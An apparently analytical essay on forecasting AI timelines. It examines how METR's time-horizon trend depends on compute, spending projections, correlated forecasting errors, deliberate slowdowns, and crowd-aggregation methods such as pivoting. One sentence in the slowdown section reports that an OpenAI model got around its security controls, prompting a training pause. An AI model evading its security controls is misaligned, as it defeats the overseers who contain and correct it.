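The first two factors are constants, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too, as in the example of the five groups. These growth rates are logarithmic, so slowing from a fourfold to a twofold increase a year counts as halving.

The argument that e is constant comes from the historical record. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. In this model, that is possible only if e didn't change. But any two steadily growing series would show the same pattern, so Whitfill and colleagues also looked for cases where compute varied and algorithms didn't.

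The researchers used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each containing models of several sizes trained with essentially the same methods. If the theoretical model is right, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give straight lines with the same slope in both families. Some Llama horizons came from METR's tasks, measured less carefully than usual, and the researchers inferred the others from benchmark scores. After they allowed for a different starting level in each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points.

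The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text, which left the largest ones with too little for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the single slope explained 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms don't improve.

They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families and some of the flattening remained. The test also covers only training compute. By the estimates they use, better algorithms contribute nearly as much to horizon growth as training compute does, but there is no comparable test of the claim that experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve.

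One forecast takes the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth at OpenAI and applies it to the company's own spending projections up to 2030. It assumes that the amount of compute a dollar buys will keep growing at its past rate. On these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. The 50% horizon reaches one month of work in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend is simply extended. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than it would on the extended trend.

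The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter at any given time, so it has more doublings left to complete at the slow rate when the slowdown begins. The slower groups in the table above are delayed more for the same reason. The slowdown delays the group with a 3.5-month doubling time by 12.5 months and the group with a six-month doubling time by 30 months, which doubles the range of dates.

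Whitfill and colleagues also tried letting e decline as compute grows, to match the flattening in their data. This raised the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success from two years to seven. They regard their main results as a lower bound if returns to compute are diminishing and an upper bound if returns are increasing.

### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is in the second equation, where compute is the only input to research and there is no term for human or AI researchers. This rules out a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough to keep speeding up without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast applies only until such an acceleration begins, if it does.

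In an appendix they add human labour, which changes the result little. They find that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This calculation uses estimates for OpenAI, where labour has a weight of 0.67 in research and compute 0.33, and staff grows 1.6-fold a year.

AI systems that do research could greatly increase research labour. On the same estimates, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the horizon growing at its old pace. No company could hire that fast. But Cotra estimated that Anthropic's labour uplift was perhaps tenfold, which would have been enough if most of it came within the past year. The company would then need another sevenfold increase the next year, and again the year after.

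Whether AI could supply those increases by itself depends on how much each improvement in algorithms adds to research labour. If doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then under the OpenAI estimates the added research offsets only 64% of the extra difficulty of the next doubling (0.67 × 0.95 ≈ 0.64), so progress would still slow without more compute. If each doubling also made the AI researchers more capable, so that effective labour tripled, the figure would be just over 100% and the acceleration would sustain itself. The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham have since taken up the question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR.

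The other weak point is the spending projection, which dates from September 2025. At that time, OpenAI expected to spend about $350 billion on rented servers through 2030, plus about $100 billion on backup servers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to spend $100 billion over five years on backup servers* (2025). OpenAI has raised its plans twice since. It gave investors a figure of about $600 billion in February 2026, and a July presentation put it at $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

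These figures may not cover exactly the same things, but the latest is roughly 1.9 to 2.4 times the earliest, depending on whether the backup servers are counted. In the model, horizons have grown roughly in proportion to compute, so if OpenAI had about twice as much compute in every year, its horizon would be about one doubling further along. A doubling takes seven months at METR's original pace, or 14 if the growth rate has halved, so the extra compute would shorten the four-year delay but not remove it. If OpenAI spends most of the extra money in 2029 and 2030, however, the slowdown starts later, and the delay could shrink by more.

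Companies may also not spend as much as they project. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) gives OpenAI's expected revenue from 2026 to 2030 as $840 billion, less than its planned spending on compute alone. The company raised $122 billion in March and is on course to use it up by 2028. The remaining spending depends on money that investors haven't yet committed. An outsider can reasonably think that the 2025 projection was too low and the 2026 one is too high.

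The model's starting point is also out of date. On METR's November tasks, GPT-6 Astra already has a time horizon of about one working week. The slowdown Whitfill and colleagues describe would begin from a longer horizon than they expected, so fewer doublings would be needed to reach a month of work. Their date of 2033 now looks too late even if they are right about how compute affects growth.

### One cause behind several measures

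In August, the AI Futures Project's horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave similar dates. But a slowdown in compute would probably affect all three quantities.

Models trained with more compute complete longer tasks, which raises METR's horizon, and do better on the benchmarks that make up the Epoch Capabilities Index. They are also more useful to programmers, which raises uplift, and to paying customers, which raises revenue. Companies also need compute to serve those customers, so a chip shortage could hold back revenue even if demand was strong. Revenue helps pay for the next round of chips, so slower sales would eventually slow the horizon's growth.

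An unusually large training run could have a similar effect in the other direction. Todd suggested that the jump with Claude Mythos Preview might reflect an increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Revenue at the leading companies was accelerating at about the same time. If one big purchase of compute contributed to the rise in both the index and revenue, anyone who treated them as separate evidence of a lasting change of pace would be partly counting the same event twice, and forecasts based on either would be too early.

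Suppose each of three methods has two sources of error: its own measurements, with a standard deviation of six months, and a possible break in compute growth, which affects all three, with a standard deviation of nine months. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.69, as in the five-group example, and the three methods are worth about 1.3 independent ones. While compute grows steadily, though, the shared error doesn't appear. The methods would agree to within several months year after year, and that agreement would be no evidence of how they'd perform in a slowdown.

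OpenAI's own plans already include something of a bend in its revenue trend. According to CNA, the company expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. Revenue had recently been growing three- to fourfold a year. On a log scale, the planned growth rate is about half the old growth rate or less. A forecaster who extends the recent trend must therefore think the projections OpenAI gives its investors are far too low.

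Compute doesn't drive every trend, and using several methods protects forecasters against a fault in one series, such as time horizons inflated by heavy training on tasks that are easy to check. It protects them much less against a change in something that drives all the series.

### When growth speeds up

The clearest break so far has been upward. When OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025, its time horizon of about 110 minutes was 4.4 doublings short of a 40-hour working week. At METR's original doubling time of 207 days, models would have reached a one-week horizon in late 2027, and the ends of METR's 95% interval gave April 2027 and March 2028. Measured on METR's new tasks, GPT-6 Astra had reached a one-week horizon by November 2026.

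METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the result looks just like the upward case in the five-group example. The actual date came before the interval began, because the interval accounted for uncertainty about the old slope but not for the chance that the slope would change.

Epoch AI points out that several things changed within a few months when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Companies began letting models use more compute while answering, did more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a checkable result), and produced models that write out long chains of reasoning. A forecaster fitting curves in early 2024 had no data from after these changes, so they couldn't have drawn the separate line for reasoning models that later fitted best.

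This break fits poorly with the theory that horizons grow in proportion to compute. METR's newer fit, from 2023 onwards, has horizons doubling every 131 days, about 1.6 times as fast as doubling every 207 days. If compute alone had caused that, it would have had to grow about 11-fold a year, up from four- or fivefold. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the later acceleration at Anthropic. The ratio between horizon growth and compute growth can evidently change. Whitfill and colleagues also leave out the compute that models use while answering, which was one of the things that changed in 2024.

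Compute could still matter as much as they think. If reasoning models raised the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth once and it then stayed constant, halving compute growth would still halve horizon growth, though from a higher starting rate.

Part of the recent speedup may also be temporary. If a company increases the share of its training compute devoted to reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% in two years, its reinforcement learning compute grows fiftyfold, on top of any growth in total compute. After that, the share can at most double, so reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the total. If this shift explains much of the progress since 2024, everyone who fits a line to the years since 2024 is extrapolating a one-time gain and will forecast dates that are too early. Forecasters who still use the full series since 2019 would then be more accurate, although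 they did worse in 2025 and 2026, which may be why there are fewer of them now.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies or governments could also bend the trend deliberately, but many of the best-known forecasts explicitly assume that they won't. The AI Futures Project's August dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

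Forecasters have good reasons for the condition. People deciding whether to slow AI down need to know how fast it would progress if they didn't. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast partly to argue for a pause, and allowing for the chance that readers would take their advice would have made the situation look less urgent. Forecasting what is technically possible is also a different skill from forecasting politics, and a group may be good at only one.

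But readers often drop the condition when they repeat the date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 20% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

so a milestone that was more likely than not becomes slightly less likely than not. Forecasts on Metaculus generally concern what will actually happen, slowdown or no slowdown. Averaging them with the AI Futures Project's dates combines answers to two different questions. And if every forecast in an average carries the same condition, the average has no allowance for a slowdown at all, however many forecasts go into it.

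The condition mattered less when a slowdown seemed remote. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. The Indian Express names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters, and Donald Trump and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang as opponents. That month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its security controls. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran until the end of October, still found progress at about twice the old speed, so the endorsement hadn't visibly slowed that company by then.

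On 30 November, less than three weeks after Lifland and colleagues published their dates, Anthropic announced that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to safety and security concerns. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* puts the delay at six weeks or more. It also reports a new rule that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model to improve its successors for 14 days.

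A six-week delay is small next to the breaks considered so far. It moves a date back by at most six weeks, whether the milestone is two doublings away or twenty, because growth then resumes at the old rate. Anthropic's smaller-scale research is continuing, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But the company has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January, and it is moving well over a hundred people from capabilities and other work to safety and security.

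The 14-day wait could matter more, because it recurs with every new model. Three of Anthropic's internal models finished training between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. If each had advanced the frontier and all research had stopped for two weeks afterwards, the company would have lost a quarter of its pace. In the five-group example, a 25% cut in growth after month 12 would move the middle date from 31.5 months to 38. The real effect should be much smaller, since researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait.

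Neither measure binds Anthropic's competitors, and one of them could take the lead while Anthropic waits. A law would bind them too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed federal legislation with tests before each new training run and a form of speed limit, and OpenAI's leaders have suggested limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. If either proposal became law in the United States, every forecast that assumes full-speed development would stop applying on the same day.

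Nobody could then score those forecasts, since a conditional forecast is neither right nor wrong when its condition fails. Smaller measures are harder to classify. If no superhuman AI researcher has arrived by the end of 2027, the forecasters may call the delays and pauses a substantial slowdown, while their critics may reply that six weeks at one company can't explain why none has arrived.

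## Ways to reduce dependence, and what they cost

Forecasters who already know METR's chart can still look for evidence elsewhere, and the people who collect and combine their forecasts can keep the chart from crowding out their other knowledge. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly on questions that resolve much sooner than AI timelines.

### Private estimates and stated sources

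The simplest remedy is to collect everyone's forecast before they see anyone else's. Da and Huang tested this in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019) on Estimize, a website where analysts, students and other volunteers forecast companies' earnings. Users could normally see the site's consensus before forecasting. In 2015 the site hid the consensus from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks, then showed it to them and let them revise.

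Seeing other people's forecasts made individuals more accurate but their average less accurate. Of the 13 stocks in the pilot, the average of the blind forecasts beat the average of the revised ones for ten, lost for two and tied for one. Da and Huang attributed the loss of accuracy to less diverse opinions, because people who had seen the consensus put less weight on their own information. Early mistakes by influential users also tended to remain in the final consensus, and those users were no more accurate than anyone else. Estimize switched to blind forecasting that November. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the site's consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when users couldn't see each other's estimates and 57% of the time when they could.

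In a blind round, forecasters record their forecasts before seeing anyone else's. Readers who follow a single forecaster get a worse forecast this way, because that forecaster does better after looking at what others think. It also isn't clear how to run a blind round among people who have read each other's timelines for years. If they all privately extend METR's trend, their forecasts will still share its errors.

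Forecasters can still talk after making their first forecasts. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) tested a procedure in which people make a forecast, discuss their reasoning, and then make a second forecast privately and anonymously. It performed well on geopolitical questions. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov, 2017) found that forecasts from teams beat prediction markets, but only after statistical adjustments such as giving more weight to people with good records.

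Organisers can also ask people what their forecasts are based on. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of explanations from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Explanations can help show whether people disagree because they have different evidence or read the same evidence differently.

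Someone who knows which source each forecaster used can average the forecasts within each source, then average across sources. Suppose five forecasters rely on METR's trend and all say 2028, while three others, each with separate evidence, say 2031, 2033 and 2035. The plain mean is late 2029. Counting the METR group as one forecaster gives late 2031. The weight of METR's trend then no longer depends on how many people used it, but a weight of one quarter is arbitrary too. If the trend is much better evidence than the other three sources, the plain mean was closer to the right answer.

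### Leaving one trend out

Stated sources also make it possible to recompute a forecast without one of them. Anyone can do something similar with the AI Futures Model, because its website can run the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods separately. If removing METR's time horizon moved the combined date by three years, readers would know how much the forecast depended on it.

In August the three methods nearly agreed, so removing any one of them would have changed little, which can be falsely reassuring. Suppose two methods that use the same capability index both give 2028, and a third, which doesn't use it, gives 2034. The mean is 2030. Removing one of the 2028 methods moves the mean only to 2031, but removing the index eliminates both and moves it to 2034. The test therefore has to remove a source along with everything derived from it. In the AI Futures Model, that isn't possible for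 the projection of effective compute, because none of the three methods can produce a date without it.

Kokotajlo had one check that didn't use the projection. He and his co-authors graded the *AI 2027* scenario and found that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of its pace. The scenario starts in spring 2025 and reaches the automated coder milestone 1.75 years later. At 75% of that pace, the milestone would take 2.3 years and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that he moved his forecast one month earlier because of this. But his own team largely wrote the scenario. A constant percentage would also give the wrong date if the scenario's early stages were too fast and its later ones too slow, or the reverse.

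The recomputed date is mainly useful for showing how sensitive the forecast is to the source left out. It may well be a worse forecast than the original, because that source could be the best one available.

### Asking about a break directly

Two forecasters can publish nearly the same average date from very different assumptions. One might give a 10% chance that METR's trend slows for good, and expect a milestone in 2028 if it doesn't and 2036 if it does, which averages to late 2028. Another might give a 40% chance of a slowdown, with dates of 2027 and 2032, which averages to 2029. If the trend then slowed, their forecasts would be four years apart. Asking each forecaster for the probability and both dates would reveal this in advance, and readers who disagreed about the chance of a slowdown could substitute their own.

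Direct questions also catch misunderstandings. Until August, the AI Futures Project's supplementary material implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. When the forecasters discussed it, they realised they hadn't thought much about the question and that some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They then settled on assuming full-speed development.

In Halstead's August forecast, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. He was worried about unknown unknowns, AI that is hard to trust, and rough input data. He also had reasons to expect faster progress, including higher spending by AI companies than the model assumed. Because he combined all of these in a single adjustment, a reader who shares only some of his views can't tell how much of it to keep.

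Forecasters seem able to answer conditional questions sensibly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters said how various test results would change their forecasts. Both groups thought it would be informative if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. They agreed that beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench wouldn't be very informative, because many already expected that by 2027. Recording such answers beforehand makes it easier to judge whether a forecaster revised in response to the evidence or to other people's revisions.

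A question about whether a trend will break needs a definition of a break, such as METR's fitted doubling time for the next 12 months being longer than eight months. Noisy measurements could then meet that definition even if the trend hadn't changed. The harder problem is that forecasters have seen very few breaks, so a whole panel might settle on a 30% chance because it sounds moderate. In the earlier example of five groups, if the right probability was 60%, their average forecast would still be about six months too early after they had adjusted for a 30% chance.

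### Asking what others will say

Palley and Soll proposed a correction for shared information in 2019, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. Each person gives an estimate and also guesses the average of everyone else's. Someone who knows only what everybody knows will give the same number twice. Someone with private evidence will include it in their own estimate but expect other people to be closer to the common view. The gap between the two averages therefore indicates which way the private evidence points, and the correction, called pivoting, moves the estimate further in that direction:

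corrected estimate = F + ψ(F − G)

F is the average estimate and G is the average guess about others. Palley and Soll's cautious version, the minimal pivot, sets ψ to 1. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues for setting it to 2, which makes the corrected estimate 3F − 2G. Suppose a panel's own dates average 2029 and its guesses about others average 2028.5. The minimal pivot gives 2029.5 and the neutral pivot gives

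3 × 2029 − 2 × 2028.5 = 2030

The neutral pivot goes as far as it can without risking a worse result than the plain mean, at least in the model that Rilling uses. Everyone in the model has the same shared evidence, which would give a date S by itself. A fraction p of them also have private evidence, to which they give a weight w. Let T be the date that all the evidence together supports, and let k = p × w. In a large crowd that reports accurately,

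F = S + k(T − S) and G = S + k²(T − S)

The plain mean F misses T by (1 − k)(T − S). Applying the pivot formula to F and G multiplies the size of this error by |1 − ψk|. Since k is between 0 and 1, pivoting cannot increase the error when ψ is 2, but it can when ψ is larger.

In the example, if the shared trend line alone would give 2028, then k is 0.5, T is 2030, and the neutral pivot is exactly right. If it would give mid-2026, then k is 0.8 and the best date is about 2029.6, so the neutral pivot is less than five months too late and the plain mean is more than seven months too early.

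Rilling tested the neutral pivot on twelve sets of existing data, in which people estimated calories and grocery prices, judged biased coins, predicted basketball games and answered trivia questions. The pivot beat the plain mean on all twelve. The typical error fell by 9% for calories and by 27% in one of the coin experiments, but by no more than 3% for basketball. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) uses the same two questions to give each person a different weight. In Rilling's comparison, this method did slightly worse than the neutral pivot on ten of the twelve sets.

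The crowds in those experiments had between 46 and 165 people. On a panel of five AI forecasters, one person whose guess about the others is five years off moves G by a year and the corrected date by two. If forecasters have already read each other's dates, they will guess the known average, so F and G will be equal and the correction will do nothing. The gap between F and G can also come from opinions about colleagues instead of evidence. If everyone on a panel believes that the others have been carried away by hype, G will be earlier than F, and the pivot will push the date later although nobody knows anything new. The pivot also cannot correct a mistake in METR's data, since people who rely only on those data will give the same wrong date for themselves and for others.

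Extremizing uses only the forecasters' original answers. It pushes their aggregate probability away from 50%, for example by squaring the odds. An average of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, which become 49 to 9, or about 84%. This adjustment suits forecasters who reached 70% from different evidence, like Satopää's two doctors, but 84% is too confident if they all got 70% from METR's chart.

Pivoting and extremizing can move a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose a panel's average is 70% and its members expect the others to average 80%. Their private evidence apparently supports a lower probability than the common view does, so the neutral pivot lowers the forecast to 50%, while extremizing raises it to 84%. Extremizing is therefore the riskier correction when it's unclear how much evidence a panel shares.

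### Different methods and different evidence

Corrections like these can only recover information that somebody on the panel already has. To add information, forecasters need different evidence, not just a different method. If three people fit an exponential, a power law and an accelerating curve to METR's results, all three dates will be wrong if METR overestimated how long its tasks take people. A mistake in METR's tests won't affect two people who fit exponentials, one to revenue and the other to a survey of programmers, but they could both miss a change in the growth rate.

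Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested the effect of different evidence on language models. They used 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents collected before the question resolved. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini all read the most relevant half of the documents, and each also read its own share of the rest. The copies then made forecasts, read each other's reasons and forecast again. These were the results for different versions of the experiment:

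| Version | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Evidence partly split, reasons exchanged once | 0.178 |
| Every copy reads everything, reasons exchanged once | 0.193 |
| Evidence partly split, reasons exchanged twice | 0.196 |
| One copy working alone, best result | 0.201 |
| Evidence partly split, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Evidence partly split, forecasts exchanged without reasons | 0.211 |

Splitting the evidence helped only after the copies exchanged reasons for their forecasts. Before that, each copy had only part of the evidence, and their average was slightly worse than the best single forecast. A further exchange made the result worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the copies drifting towards a consensus.

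The benefit of the split itself is uncertain. When Li and colleagues ran the full procedure three times, the error apparently averaged 0.189 (standard deviation 0.009), hardly different from the 0.193 for copies that all read everything. They report significance tests against other forecasting systems but not for this comparison.

Some members of a panel could start from revenue, others from companies' records of their own work and others from METR's chart, and they could compare reasons after making their first forecasts. However, an organiser can't hide METR's chart from AI forecasters the way Li and colleagues hid documents from language models.

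The available alternatives are much noisier than METR's series. For coding uplift, Kokotajlo had Anthropic's staff survey, which gave 4, and a METR study, which found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other settings, the automated coder is 33 months away if present uplift is 1.2 and 13 months away if it is 4. The AI Futures Project had already lowered its older estimates after an earlier METR study, and concluded that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had once believed for early 2025. One reader of its August update also objects that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without human programmers.

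Companies' records of their agents' work can cover tasks done by professionals who know the job, whereas METR compares its time horizon to what a new hire or a remote contractor could do. OpenAI's figures, for example, come from its own researchers' tasks, but OpenAI decides which figures to publish and when. Revenue is easier to check, though a price cut can change it without any change in AI.

### METR's expenditure horizon

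In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure in dollars instead of hours. An AI agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents tend to make cheap gains quickly and then stall, so the agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model estimate how much work each record took. It concluded that a 1% improvement takes roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500.

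Six models then worked alone to improve the contest's record from March 2026, each spending up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR rechecked them. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two strongest models, but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

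These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in that assumption changes the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, or almost seven doublings. METR considers the comparison between models more reliable than the horizon values themselves, but at the lowest cost even the order of the models reverses.

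For forecasters, the expenditure horizon has a clear advantage over the time horizon because it has a natural end point. If agents improve faster than people at every budget, the curves for agents and people never cross. METR notes that if this held throughout frontier AI research, the research would be automated by many definitions. The time horizon has no such end point, and Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one year or 125.

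Forecasters can't yet extend the expenditure horizon as a trend, because METR has published results for only six models on one problem, NanoGPT. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the results don't include the newest models or people working with AI. AI companies may have trained their models on NanoGPT, which would make the agents look better than they are. A forecaster who adds the expenditure horizon to the time horizon still relies on METR for both.

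A Redwood Research post gives a more optimistic estimate, that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. Both findings could be right, because the 3% applies to tasks of a length that models complete about half the time, whereas the speedrun involves improving something that skilled people have already worked on for two years. Someone who knew only one of these results would have a quite different view of how close AI research is to automation.

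### The case for keeping the shared line

Much of this effort would be misguided if critics of diversity among forecasters are right. They can argue that trend lines have predicted AI progress better than unaided judgment, that weaker methods add their own errors, and that a common measure makes it possible to compare and score forecasts. If so, accurate forecasters would converge on METR's trend, and a more varied panel would have to include people with worse evidence.

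The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's test results. This doesn't show that a trend line would have done better, but METR's time-horizon series allows a rough comparison. Extending the series for a year from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 gives about 19, 37 or 92 hours, for doubling times of 196, 131 or 89 days. In November 2026, recent models were at about 40 hours, on somewhat different tasks. Cotra's January forecast, which she had adjusted using her judgment, was 24 hours.

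The 131-day line did very well, but Cotra came closer than either of the other lines. So extrapolation worked for someone who chose the right line, which took judgment. Lifland's experience also favours the model over the forecaster's adjustment. His team's first model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August he thought this had been wise, but by November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027. None of this tests forecasts of the milestones themselves, which also depend on the horizon each milestone requires.

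A weaker forecaster can make an average better or worse, depending on how their errors relate to everyone else's. By the diversity theorem, adding someone improves the average if diversity rises by more than the average individual squared error does. Suppose five people forecast 2029 for a milestone that arrives in 2031, and a sixth says 2038. The sixth forecast is by far the worst, and it raises the average squared error from 4 to 11.5. But it also raises diversity from 0 to 11.25, so the squared error of the mean falls from 4 to 0.25. If the milestone had arrived in 2029, the first five would have been exactly right, and adding the sixth would have made the average a year and a half too late.

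Nobody knows beforehand which case applies, so the useful question is whether a newcomer helps on average across many questions. Suppose that nobody is biased and everyone gets equal weight. The newcomer then helps as long as their typical miss, divided by the typical miss of the existing forecast, is below these limits:

| Correlation between the newcomer's error and the existing forecast's | Joining one forecaster | Joining the average of five |
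|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

A forecaster who joins a panel of five can be three times as inaccurate as the panel and still improve it, provided their errors are independent. If their errors mostly come from the same chart as the panel's, they have to be nearly as good as the panel. The argument against adding weaker methods therefore applies to another, cruder way of extending METR's trend, but often not to a crude method with its own data. Newcomers given less than equal weight can be even less accurate and still help. In practice, people have to guess the correlation, and it's easy to mistake an unusual conclusion for independent evidence.

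When forecasters all predict the same measure, their answers can be compared directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes asking AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about near-term progress on METR's time horizon, and METR's results will show who was right. The institute also hopes to find out which panelists were most accurate on its benchmark questions and what they believe about other topics. Forecasts could then be weighted by skill, which is hard when everyone forecasts something different.

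This is a good reason to ask everyone the same questions, but people can answer a question about METR's next result using any evidence they like. Companies can also influence a common measure of their models. *How to game the METR plot* warns that because the topics of METR's tasks are public, an AI company could raise its models' time horizons by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. Forecasters who extended the trend would then score well on METR's next result for a reason that has little to do with when AI can automate research.
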